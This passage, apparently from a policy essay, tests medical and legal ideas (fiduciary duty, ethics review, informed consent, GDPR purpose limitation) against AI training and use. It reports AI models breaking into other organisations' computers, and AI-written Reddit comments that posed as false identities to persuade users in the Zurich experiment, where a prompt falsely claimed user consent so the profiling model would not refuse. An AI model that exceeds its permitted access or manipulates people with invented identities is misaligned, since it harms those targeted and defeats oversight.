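The gap in aims has hardly narrowed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings and that some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. In its leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Commercial pressure does not always win, since Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Still, that caution is the company's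 choice, whereas a surgeon owes patients care whatever the employer decides.

### Companies as information fiduciaries

Legislators could impose the missing duty. Balkin (2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties about information because of the relationship in which they obtained it. Doctors and lawyers are the traditional examples. Their clients lack the skill to judge their work and cannot watch it, but are encouraged to trust them. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position because they invite trust while keeping their operations secret, and users cannot know what will happen to their information.

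Balkin was also addressing a problem in American constitutional law, where companies can argue that limits on their use of data violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A doctor has no right to publish a patient's secrets, though a stranger who learned them might. If online companies are fiduciaries, the government can restrict them on the same ground. Balkin accepted that their duties might be more limited than a doctor's and would depend on the kind of trust each business encourages.

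The idea of treating companies as information fiduciaries became popular with legislators, and a Senate bill, the Data Care Act, proposed to write it into federal law. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook also sounded supportive, according to Pozen's *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019). Pozen and his co-author Lina Khan, who later led the US Federal Trade Commission, thought companies had little to fear from the model. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their judgement that it could solve only a small fraction of the problems with online platforms, and even that only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the model's supporters are "a bit fuzzy" about how a company could owe loyalty to both users and shareholders.

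This objection goes too far as a general claim about companies. Shareholders own hospital chains and banks that manage trusts, and those businesses owe duties to patients and beneficiaries. Directors may not break the law to raise profits, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they can do for shareholders, just as a pollution rule does. The objection is much stronger for a business such as an advertising-funded social network, which earns its money by using what it knows about people to influence them. A duty of loyalty that let the business survive would have to permit this influence, and so would forbid very little.

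Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, also feared that the fiduciary model would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation too early. Judging by the White House accord seven years later, they seem to have been right to worry about complacency, though it came from a voluntary pledge rather than the fiduciary model.

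Chatbots suit Balkin's model better than social networks do, at least when users pay by subscription. The person with the nosebleed tells the company about a heart condition and a drug, much as they would tell a doctor. A fiduciary rule would forbid the company from selling that information to an insurer or using it to push a remedy, and a court could easily apply the rule. The rule would suit an assistant that shops on someone's behalf even better, because the assistant should not favour sellers who pay its maker.

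However, the duty covers what the company does with information, not the quality of its answers. The 20 people whom the detailed answer misled in the earlier example would have no claim under it. An organisation whose computers an AI model broke into would have no claim either, because it was never a user. The duty restores a doctor's duty of confidentiality but leaves out most of the duty of care.

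### What research ethics boards can reach

The other borrowed institution is the research ethics board, which reviews studies on people before they start and can refuse permission. In the United States its authority comes mainly from the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations that grew out of the Belmont Report. The rule applies only to research that the government conducts or funds and that involves a "human subject". A human subject is a living person whom the researcher interacts with or does something to, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

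Suppose a university team wants to train a model to detect depression from old posts on a public forum. The writers are not human subjects, because the team never contacts them and the posts are not private, so the board has nothing to review. If the posts come from a closed group, the team may qualify for an exemption by recording them without anything that identifies the writers. The rule does not apply to a company that does the same work with its own money.

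This gap existed before today's models. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether emotions spread from one person to another. Researchers at Cornell University helped design and analyse the study, but Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In 2016 two Danish researchers published data from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, including answers about sex and politics, and defended themselves by saying the data was already public. Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford warned that year that a planned revision of the Common Rule would leave most data science, especially work on public datasets, outside review. The revision took effect in 2018 and kept the exemption for public information.

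The exemption made sense when it first appeared in 1981. Researchers could learn little from published records beyond what the records stated, so reading them did nobody new harm. A model trained on millions of posts can infer things the writers never disclosed, and its users can apply those inferences to people who never posted. The rule would not protect them even without the exemption, because under it boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. This limit keeps boards from blocking studies whose conclusions they dislike, but for AI it excludes most of the harm, which usually begins when someone uses the finished system.

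Even a board with unlimited staff and no political pressure would have to let the depression study through, so the fault lies in the rule, not its enforcement. The rule does not require boards to review public data or effects on society. Legislators could require review of public data, though this would add a lot of paperwork for harmless studies. Reviewing effects on society would be a different job, and boards whose members are chosen to protect participants may be poor at it. Boards can also review a study and still fail to protect the people in it, as the Reddit persuasion experiment in Zurich showed.

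One attempted remedy is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which has been a condition of some AI research grants there since 2020. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society, and a panel from several disciplines discusses how to reduce them. In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and more than half of the researchers who answered a survey felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. The method works because applicants need the grant, but a company that pays for its own research can decline to take part.

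## Informed consent

Where no ethics board has authority over a project, people's main protection is often their own consent. AI companies routinely ask for it by having users click to accept a privacy policy. This idea of consent comes from medical research, where it meant a conversation between a researcher and a subject, and a web form preserves only part of that conversation.

### From Nuremberg to the web form

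Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five parts. The patient must be competent to decide and must choose voluntarily, without force, deceit or undue pressure. The doctor must disclose the facts that matter, and the patient must understand them. The patient must also authorise a specific act. In the earlier example, a surgeon took out a healthy gallbladder during an appendix operation. The patient may have been competent, well informed and willing, but had authorised a different act.

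American judges wrote *The Nuremberg Code* into their 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors. Its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject have enough "knowledge and comprehension" to make an enlightened decision. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent. The Belmont Report of 1979 named three elements of consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness. According to HPU's *Informed Consent*, a university guide for researchers, subjects should also hear about alternative treatments, be able to ask questions and be free to withdraw at any time. Unlike the Nuremberg Code, the Belmont Report let someone else give permission for people who cannot decide for themselves, such as small children.

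Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, an organisation must be able to prove that it obtained consent. It must ask in plain language, separately from other matters, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether the organisation refused its service to people who would not hand over data the service didn't need. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that a pre-ticked box does not count as valid consent.

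The GDPR's consent rules are at least as strict as the medical ones on proof and withdrawal, but weaker on comprehension. A company has to write an intelligible notice, but nobody has to check whether readers understood it, as a doctor can by asking a patient to explain the operation back to her. For online services, the test of competence was reduced to an age limit of 16, which member states can set as low as 13. Consent is also no longer essential, because the GDPR allows five other grounds for using personal data, including legitimate interests.

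Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that patients are asked to consent only after expert peers and review boards have judged the risks worthwhile, so there are limits to what anyone may ask of them. In privacy, they argue, consent has been the only safeguard, and almost any practice becomes permissible once someone agrees. That describes American practice better than European law, since the GDPR's other principles still bind a company after a user has agreed. But the difference they describe explains why a badly written form does less damage in a hospital than on a website.

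### What the operating theatre supplied

Informed consent works for surgery because one surgeon asks one patient about a known procedure, and the patient bears most of the harm if it goes wrong. The rule leaves these conditions unstated, and none of them holds when a developer trains a general-purpose model.

A surgeon asks for a patient's consent and then operates. With a language model, one organisation may collect the web pages, another may train the model, and thousands of firms may build products with it. Often none of them asks the writers directly. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) notes that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content. The people who wrote the posts had agreed only to Reddit's terms.

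Even a writer who consented could not consent for everyone mentioned in the text. A woman who describes her brother's addiction on a forum, or asks a chatbot how to help him, can consent for herself but not for him.

A surgeon can explain the steps and risks of an appendix operation, but a developer cannot tell someone whose posts train a general-purpose model what she is agreeing to, because customers have yet to think of many of its uses. Barocas and Nissenbaum argued eight years before ChatGPT that advance notice of data mining is impossible when its value lies in unanticipated uses. The harm may also fall on strangers, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with the model.

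Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, concludes that indiscriminate scraping of almost the entire internet "logically excludes" consent as a legal basis. That is true of scraping, but developers can train models without it. A regulator with enough staff could order a developer to train only on text from people who had agreed, and the developer would know how to comply. In 2025, researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI trained small models on text that was openly licensed or out of copyright. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 models of the same size. Open licences give permission from the writers but not from the people they write about. Still, companies choose to scrape because it yields more data at lower cost, so the loss of consent in training is partly a commercial choice that lawmakers have tolerated.

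The conditions for informed consent vary when AI is used on a person rather than trained on their data. A user who chats with an AI about her own health resembles a patient, except that what she consents to is open-ended. A job applicant rejected by a model may not know there was anything to refuse.

### 244 hours a year

Long before chatbots, people received more requests for consent than they could read. In 2008, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated what it would cost Americans to read the policy of every website they visited once a year. They measured the policies of the 75 most popular sites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, the median takes ten minutes. They estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so

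1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 14,620 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year.

That is 40 minutes a day, compared with the estimated 72 minutes a day people spent online. The time was worth about $781 billion nationwide, while all American online advertising brought in about $21 billion in 2007.

McDonald and Cranor (2008) conclude that reading the privacy policy of every site a person visits would take 201 hours a year, but their own inputs give 244, the figure also reported in Tkacik (2017), *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, an article from Cranor's university. The number of sites is the least certain input. No one had measured how many different sites people visit in a year, so McDonald and Cranor multiplied monthly counts by twelve and assumed that about 70 percent of the total were new. Skimming each policy to answer a single question would still take 154 hours. The web has changed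 since 2008, and the estimate is now mainly useful as evidence that individual consent was failing for ordinary websites before anyone applied it to AI.

A language model could spare people much of the reading, since it can get through 1,462 privacy policies in minutes and flag those that allow the sale of health data. But a parent who learns that the school's homework platform allows this still has to accept the policy because the school offers no alternative, so the choice is no freer than before. Summaries also face what Barocas and Nissenbaum call the transparency paradox, in which a notice simple enough to follow leaves out the details that matter. If the software also clicks "accept", the company learns only what a program predicted its user would want, which doesn't fit well with a definition of consent based on the person's own wishes.

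### What other people's consent reveals

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that consent would fail even if notices were perfect and everyone read them, because a company can use data from people who agreed to learn about people who refused. Their example is the American retailer Target. Some customers told Target they were pregnant by signing up to its baby shower registry. Its analysts looked for what these women bought that other shoppers did not, then searched for the same purchases in everyone else's records.

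Refusing to disclose a fact can achieve little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a store has 100,000 customers, 2,000 of them pregnant, and 1,000 of the pregnant customers join the registry. From their purchases, the store derives a pattern that fits 80 percent of pregnant customers and 2 percent of the others. Of the 99,000 customers who did not join, 1,000 are pregnant, and the pattern flags 800 of them along with 1,960 who are not pregnant. If a customer who did not join has matching purchases, the store's estimate of the chance that she is pregnant rises from 1 percent to 29 percent. Her joining would have added one record to 1,000 and barely changed the pattern. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", since a few people who disclose a fact make the choice for everyone who shares their visible traits.

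Medicine depends on the same kind of inference. Doctors use data from volunteers in a heart study to estimate the risks of patients who refused to take part, and few of those patients would object. Whether the inference is wrong therefore depends on who uses it and for what, which an individual's consent to data collection does not address. Barocas and Nissenbaum similarly conclude that somebody has to judge whether a practice is legitimate before anyone is asked to agree to it.

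### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView. In this Reddit forum of almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Posters did not know that they were in an experiment or that AI had written some of the replies.

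The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post the system wrote 16 candidates, a model picked the best, and an account posted it after a short delay. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

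| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on the forum's winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but users later deleted more than half of these, so the results cover only the remaining 478. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. In 43 percent, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This confounds the comparison with humans, because the data don't show how many deltas the accounts earned with their arguments and how many with false identities. Profiling the users, the most intrusive part of the design,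 raised the rate of deltas by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The study had been through ethics review. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a faculty committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers told nobody and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. According to the forum's moderators, they also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again. The prompt for the profiling model contained the false statement that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably to keep the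 model from refusing.

The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish, and apologised. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible.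 The university's ethics committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that people on this forum ask to hear opposing arguments. Posters had asked for arguments, but from people who were what they claimed to be. As for feasibility, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which participants gave informed consent at the start. The experimenters told them that they might see persuasive information, and a monitoring system flagged unsafe exchanges. Participants who expect persuasion may be harder to persuade, which makes this design less realistic. Psychologists who study deception have long accepted this loss of realism by telling people that they are in a study while withholding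 its exact purpose.

The concept of consent applied easily to the Reddit case. The rule was clear and the committee's advice was mostly right, but the committee had no power to stop the project. The concept falls short because it leaves out some of the people affected. Even if all the posters had agreed, thousands of other people who read the comments would not have. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University also asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members suspected one another of being bots.

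Researchers still do experiments on Reddit without asking users for consent. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes one in which openly labelled bots and human accounts gave users awards. The researchers did not ask beforehand because they wanted realistic conditions, and planned to tell users through a single public post when they published. The risk was far smaller than in the Zurich study and the bots did not pretend to be people, but the users had no more chance to refuse.

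### When a doctor can ask

Informed consent is most likely to carry over to AI in clinical settings. When a radiologist uses AI to help read a mammogram, there is one doctor, one patient and a tool built for a known task, and the patient bears most of the risk. The doctor can explain, listen and check that the patient has understood. People still disagree about whether the doctor has to mention the AI at all.

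In some American states, courts ask what a reasonable patient would want to know, and in others, what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, concluded in 2020 that under existing doctrine doctors would generally not be liable for failing to tell patients about AI. Some states have since passed disclosure laws. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

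The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that doctors have no general duty to disclose their use of AI. They do not tell patients which reference book or risk calculator they consulted, and a notice may help them shift blame to the patients who received it. Others worry that patients who are told will refuse better care. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard reading. If a notice led 1,000 women to refuse AI, their screening would on average find one or two fewer cancers.

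Patients who are told about an AI reader may refuse it even when it is more accurate. That is a real drawback, but a weak reason not to tell them. Most doctors in the 1961 Chicago survey also had their patients' welfare in mind when they preferred to hide cancer diagnoses. If a competent adult may refuse a transfusion that would save her life, she may refuse a more accurate reader. Hatherley's comparison of AI with a reference book fits best when the doctor forms her own judgement, and worst when she relies on an output she cannot check.

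The purpose of disclosure also depends on whether the patient can refuse. A patient can easily decline software that records a consultation and drafts the notes, so a doctor should ask. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded his appointment with such software without permission and that his record falsely stated he had consented. By contrast, a hospital that monitors every patient for early signs of sepsis may be unable to run the ward without the system. It can inform patients, but calling that consent would be misleading. When a tool decides which scans doctors read first, moving one patient up the queue moves others down without their consent.

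### Three proposed repairs

Broad consent asks people to agree once to a range of future uses. Biobanks, which store tissue and health records for research, rely on it, and an ethics or access committee then reviews proposed studies. People who sign may not understand that range as well as the researchers do. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research, under a form that allowed study of "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists also used the blood to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and in 2010 Arizona State University paid $700,000 to settle the case. A general-purpose AI model has no set range of uses to describe, so a consent form for it would have to be even broader.

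Under an opt-out, a developer may use people's data unless they object. This costs little and lets the most concerned people act. However, people who don't object may agree, or they may never have heard of the company, which is why silence does not count as consent under the GDPR. An opt-out may be a useful right to object, but using it fully would mean tracking every developer, much as the reader of 2008 would have had to track every website.

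Collective consent lets a group decide, so it suits research that could harm people other than those who sign. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) draws on work about consulting communities and on "distributed consent", in which people make their own agreement depend on that of their contacts. The CMV Mod Team objected to the Zurich study partly because experiments on a community affect the community and not only individuals. The moderators were the obvious people to ask, and they have said they would have refused. But they are volunteers whom the forum's users did not elect, and their refusal would also have decided the matter for any users who might have been glad to argue with a machine that disclosed what it was.

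## Purpose limitation and data minimisation

The principles in Article 5 of the GDPR apply to every organisation that handles personal data, whatever its legal ground for doing so. People therefore keep some protection even when nobody asks for their consent. Purpose limitation allows an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars it from processing the data further in a way that is incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

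Whether an organisation has minimised its data depends on what it uses the data for. A furniture shop needs a customer's address to deliver a sofa but not to email a receipt.

Purpose limitation allows some reuse. When an organisation wants to use data for something new, and has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
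- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns sensitive matters such as health;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The article assigns no weights to these factors. The furniture shop could probably use old delivery addresses to plan better routes, since customers would expect that and lose nothing by it, but the shop could not sell the addresses to an insurer that wants to know who owns expensive furniture.

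### A forum post from 2009

Suppose a 19-year-old wrote on a motorcycling forum in 2009, under his own name, that he had lost a warehouse job after shouting at his manager. The forum stored the post so that other riders could read it. Years later, a developer copied the forum along with billions of other pages to train a general-purpose model. In 2026 an employer uses that model to rank job applicants.

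The five factors count both for and against the training. Chatting about motorcycles has little to do with building a language model, and the writer has no relationship with the developer. But the consequences for him are small as long as the model never repeats his name, and the developer can filter names out as a safeguard. The hiring would be easy to judge if the employer had searched the forum for him, because the purposes would be unrelated and he could lose a job over something he wrote as a teenager.

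An employer may use a model to judge covering letters, relying on patterns the model learned from millions of forum posts about how people write about work and managers. A woman who is turned down for the job may never have posted anything. Purpose limitation gives her no claim over those posts, because they are not about her.

It is also unclear whether the developer has to run the test at all. The forum's owner would have to run it if it sold the archive for training. A developer who scrapes the forum has not changed its own purpose, because it wanted the text for training from the start. In its guidance on AI, the French regulator, CNIL, requires companies to run the compatibility test when they reuse data they collected themselves. Companies that take data from elsewhere must have their own legal basis and check that the source is not plainly unlawful. So a stranger who copies the post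 faces fewer questions about why it was first collected than the forum that published it. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main guidance on AI training from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. It leaves the matter open and asks those regulators to assess whether the test applies.

A developer could also argue that training is a kind of statistics, since Article 5 of the GDPR treats later use for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards. But according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, nobody may use the results to support decisions about a particular person, such as how to rank a job applicant. A minor part of the GDPR therefore already limits the use of results as well as the original records.

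### A purpose broad enough for anything

The strongest argument that purpose limitation and data minimisation both fail is that, if a developer's purpose is to build a system that can handle any task involving language, every sentence ever written is relevant and each extra one helps a little. Limiting data to what is "necessary" then excludes nothing. Purpose limitation assumes that whoever collects data has a purpose in mind, and that assumption was already failing before chatbots. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, reports that most contributions to the debate on big data found the rule incompatible with research that promises unexpected findings.

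According to CNIL, the developer of a general-purpose system can describe the type of system and its main foreseeable functions instead of listing every future use. CNIL also holds that minimisation allows very large training sets, provided the developer selects and cleans the data to leave out unnecessary personal data. On this view, "necessary" restricts the quality and relevance of the data rather than its volume.

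The EDPB only partly agrees with this. It accepts that a developer may not know how customers will use a model, but wants regulators to ask for details such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the company plans to sell it. It is stricter than CNIL about the amount of personal data, telling regulators to pay particular attention to it and to whether it is proportionate to the aim.

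The EDPB's stricter line appears workable. Researchers at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the tenth root of the amount of training text. On that estimate, removing a tenth of the text raises the error by about 1 percent, and removing half raises it by about 7 percent. A developer may therefore need an enormous amount of text and still be able to do without much of the text about private individuals. The deleted text might be unusually valuable, for instance because forums record how people really talk, but the developer can often keep the text and replace the names. A model can learn from the warehouse story how people describe a quarrel at work without learning who quarrelled.

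Minimisation still guides decisions, because a regulator with enough staff could order a developer to mask names or drop whole categories of sites. Purpose limitation gives less guidance. CNIL might accept "a model that answers questions, writes and summarises" as a description of purpose, but it covers both a homework helper and a tool for rejecting job applicants, and the regulator would struggle to name a use of the finished model that fell outside it.

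### The three-step test for legitimate interests

Besides a purpose, the developer needs a legal ground. Since it can't realistically ask millions of writers for consent, it usually relies on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator asked it to. In September the same regulator asked the EDPB how a company could show that this ground applies. The EDPB's answer sets out a test in which every step must succeed:

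1. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, as can detecting fraud.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. It has to serve the aim, and no less intrusive way of achieving it may be available. If a model trained without personal data would do, the personal data is unnecessary.
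3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This depends on the kind of data, the scale, the consequences and what people could reasonably expect.

For the 2009 post, the developer passes the first step easily. The second depends on how good an alternative has to be. The EDPB compares training with alternatives that would work "just as effectively". But in a footnote it quotes an adviser to the EU's highest court who, in an older opinion on a register of foreign residents, thought it enough for the alternative "to be able to perform adequately". The models that EleutherAI and its partners trained on openly licensed text might be adequate for a customer service bot, but they are far behind the best models of 2026. Almost any developer of a leading model will pass the second step if an alternative has to be equally effective, but many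 would fail if adequate performance were enough.

The balancing step is harder for the developer. The post was public, but its author could not have foreseen language models when he wrote it in 2009, has no connection with the developer and may have forgotten the post. The EDPB warns that mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to make people expect it, and that indiscriminate scraping can affect people significantly without enough safeguards. It adds that people who feel watched may start to censor themselves.

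A developer can tilt the balance in its favour with measures beyond those the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, and waiting between collection and training so that people can exercise their rights. The delay helps only people who hear about the collection, and the motorcyclist probably won't.

The EDPB also wants regulators to weigh what may happen after training. For example, it says that using an AI model to pre-select job applications may put the right to work at risk. An employer that uses someone else's model should check, in proportion to the risk, that the developer did not train it unlawfully. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect whether later use is lawful. In that case, the rejected applicant would keep her rights over her own application, including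 the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, but she could not challenge the employer's use of the model because of how the developer had obtained the forum post. Whether a model can be anonymous is a separate dispute about what counts as personal data.

The opinion gives regulators a method but reaches no conclusion about any particular model. It also leaves out sensitive data, for which the GDPR requires a further exception. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that when a company collects ordinary and sensitive data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. The motorcycling forum surely contains posts about injuries. Taken literally, the ruling could make scraping the forum unlawful unless an exception applies, whatever the result of the three steps.

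### Meta in Cologne

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU from 27 May, and told them in the app and by email how to object. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no equally effective alternative, since training requires large amounts of data that cannot be fully anonymised. In the balancing step, they relied on Meta's safeguards, which were to use only public posts, remove details such as names and email addresses, and leave out users who objected or made their posts private. The court conceded that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans in mid-2024 could not have expected this use, but thought the chance to object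 was enough to protect them. On sensitive data, it reasoned that the ban applies only once an affected person asks Meta to remove the material.

The ruling helps Meta more than it would help a scraper. Meta can contact its users and tell them apart, so it can offer them an objection form that works. The developer that copied the motorcycling forum has no way to write to the forum's members. Even on Facebook the safeguard is incomplete, because people without accounts who appear in a friend's post receive no email.

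The judges also treated harm from the model's later operation, such as disinformation, as not yet foreseeable and as something people could pursue separately. This is defensible in an urgent case, decided within weeks on a preliminary assessment, and Meta could not have known every future use. However, it leaves out the consequences that the EDPB wanted regulators to weigh. If nobody considers hiring when the model is trained because it is too early, and nobody examines the training when the model is used in hiring because the model is anonymous, no assessment will consider the forum post and the rejected applicant together.

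### A fine and its annulment

Regulators have also tried to enforce the existing rules. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a suitable legal ground, and had not properly informed the people concerned. It also faulted the company for failing to report a data breach and for having no age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate.

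On 18 March 2026 an Italian court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on the merits. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI set up its establishment in Ireland in February 2024, while the Italian investigation was under way, and the Garante sent its files to the Irish regulator along with its decision.

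The annulment is therefore weak evidence about whether the concepts suit AI. The Garante's main charge was that OpenAI had not chosen a legal ground before it started, which a regulator can establish from documents without deciding what a general-purpose model is for. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on Truth on the Market, a blog sceptical of heavy regulation, makes the related argument that the reform now under negotiation would achieve less than its supporters hope if it rewrote the text without reforming enforcement.

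### Tying the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want to repair purpose limitation by changing where it applies. In their example, a university hospital asks psychiatric patients to donate anonymised voice recordings and trains a model that predicts depression from speech. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not stop the hospital from selling it to an insurer, which could run it on calls to its hotline. The insurer's use falls under the GDPR, but applicants who refuse to consent will probably not get a policy.

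Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. Their purpose limitation for models would let a company train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The rule for datasets would let a company train on a dataset only if it can prove those original purposes and keeps both the training and the use within them. Both rules would apply even when the data or the model is anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also want developers to register with a supervisory authority if their models allow high-risk reuse.

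The proposal fixes a flaw in purpose limitation, which assumed that a person is harmed through the records about that person. A trained model can harm anyone it is used on, so the limit has to apply to the model itself. For the hospital, the rule is clear enough to enforce, since selling the model to an insurer would be a breach. It might also help research, because patients have more reason to donate recordings that cannot affect their insurance quotes. The rule still allows some new uses, so a hospital that states "medical care" as its purpose could later adapt the model to detect Parkinson's disease.

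The forum post is a harder case for the repaired rule. Nobody collected motorcycling chat to build a general-purpose model, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid training on it, which would rule out nearly every large language model in use. If lawmakers avoided this by accepting "general-purpose" as a purpose, the rule would exclude nothing. A workable version would probably have to ban specific uses, such as hiring and insurance, unless people gave their data with that use in mind.

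The EU's AI Act already does something similar, but it starts from how a system is used. It classes the screening of job applicants as high-risk, and a company that adapts a general-purpose system for that use takes on the duties of a provider. Those duties cover matters such as accuracy and human oversight, not whether the writers of the training text would accept the use, and lawmakers postponed the deadlines for them in July 2026. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticised the proposed Act for its focus on deployment and its exemptions for open-source and generative AI. Open models are also a problem for their own rule, because a limit on transfer does little once anyone can download the weights.

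### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would add an Article 88c on AI to the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, still subject to the tests of necessity and balance. Companies would have to show safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission described the package as simplification that would preserve existing standards.

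The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises the joint opinion that it and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, adopted in February 2026. The two regulators saw no need for the clause, noting that Opinion 28/2024 already allowed companies to rely on legitimate interests in some cases. But they welcomed a related exception for small remnants of sensitive data in AI systems, if lawmakers clarified its scope and kept safeguards in place throughout.

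In the Council, where the member states negotiate, Latvia argued that the proposals put the GDPR's technological neutrality at risk, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). A compromise text of 15 April rejected the clause, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed. But a draft of 21 May brought the idea back, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. The states were due to agree in June, but Germany and seven others asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech member of the industry federation DIGITALEUROPE. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors failed to adopt a text on 7 October but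 adopted one on 21 October.

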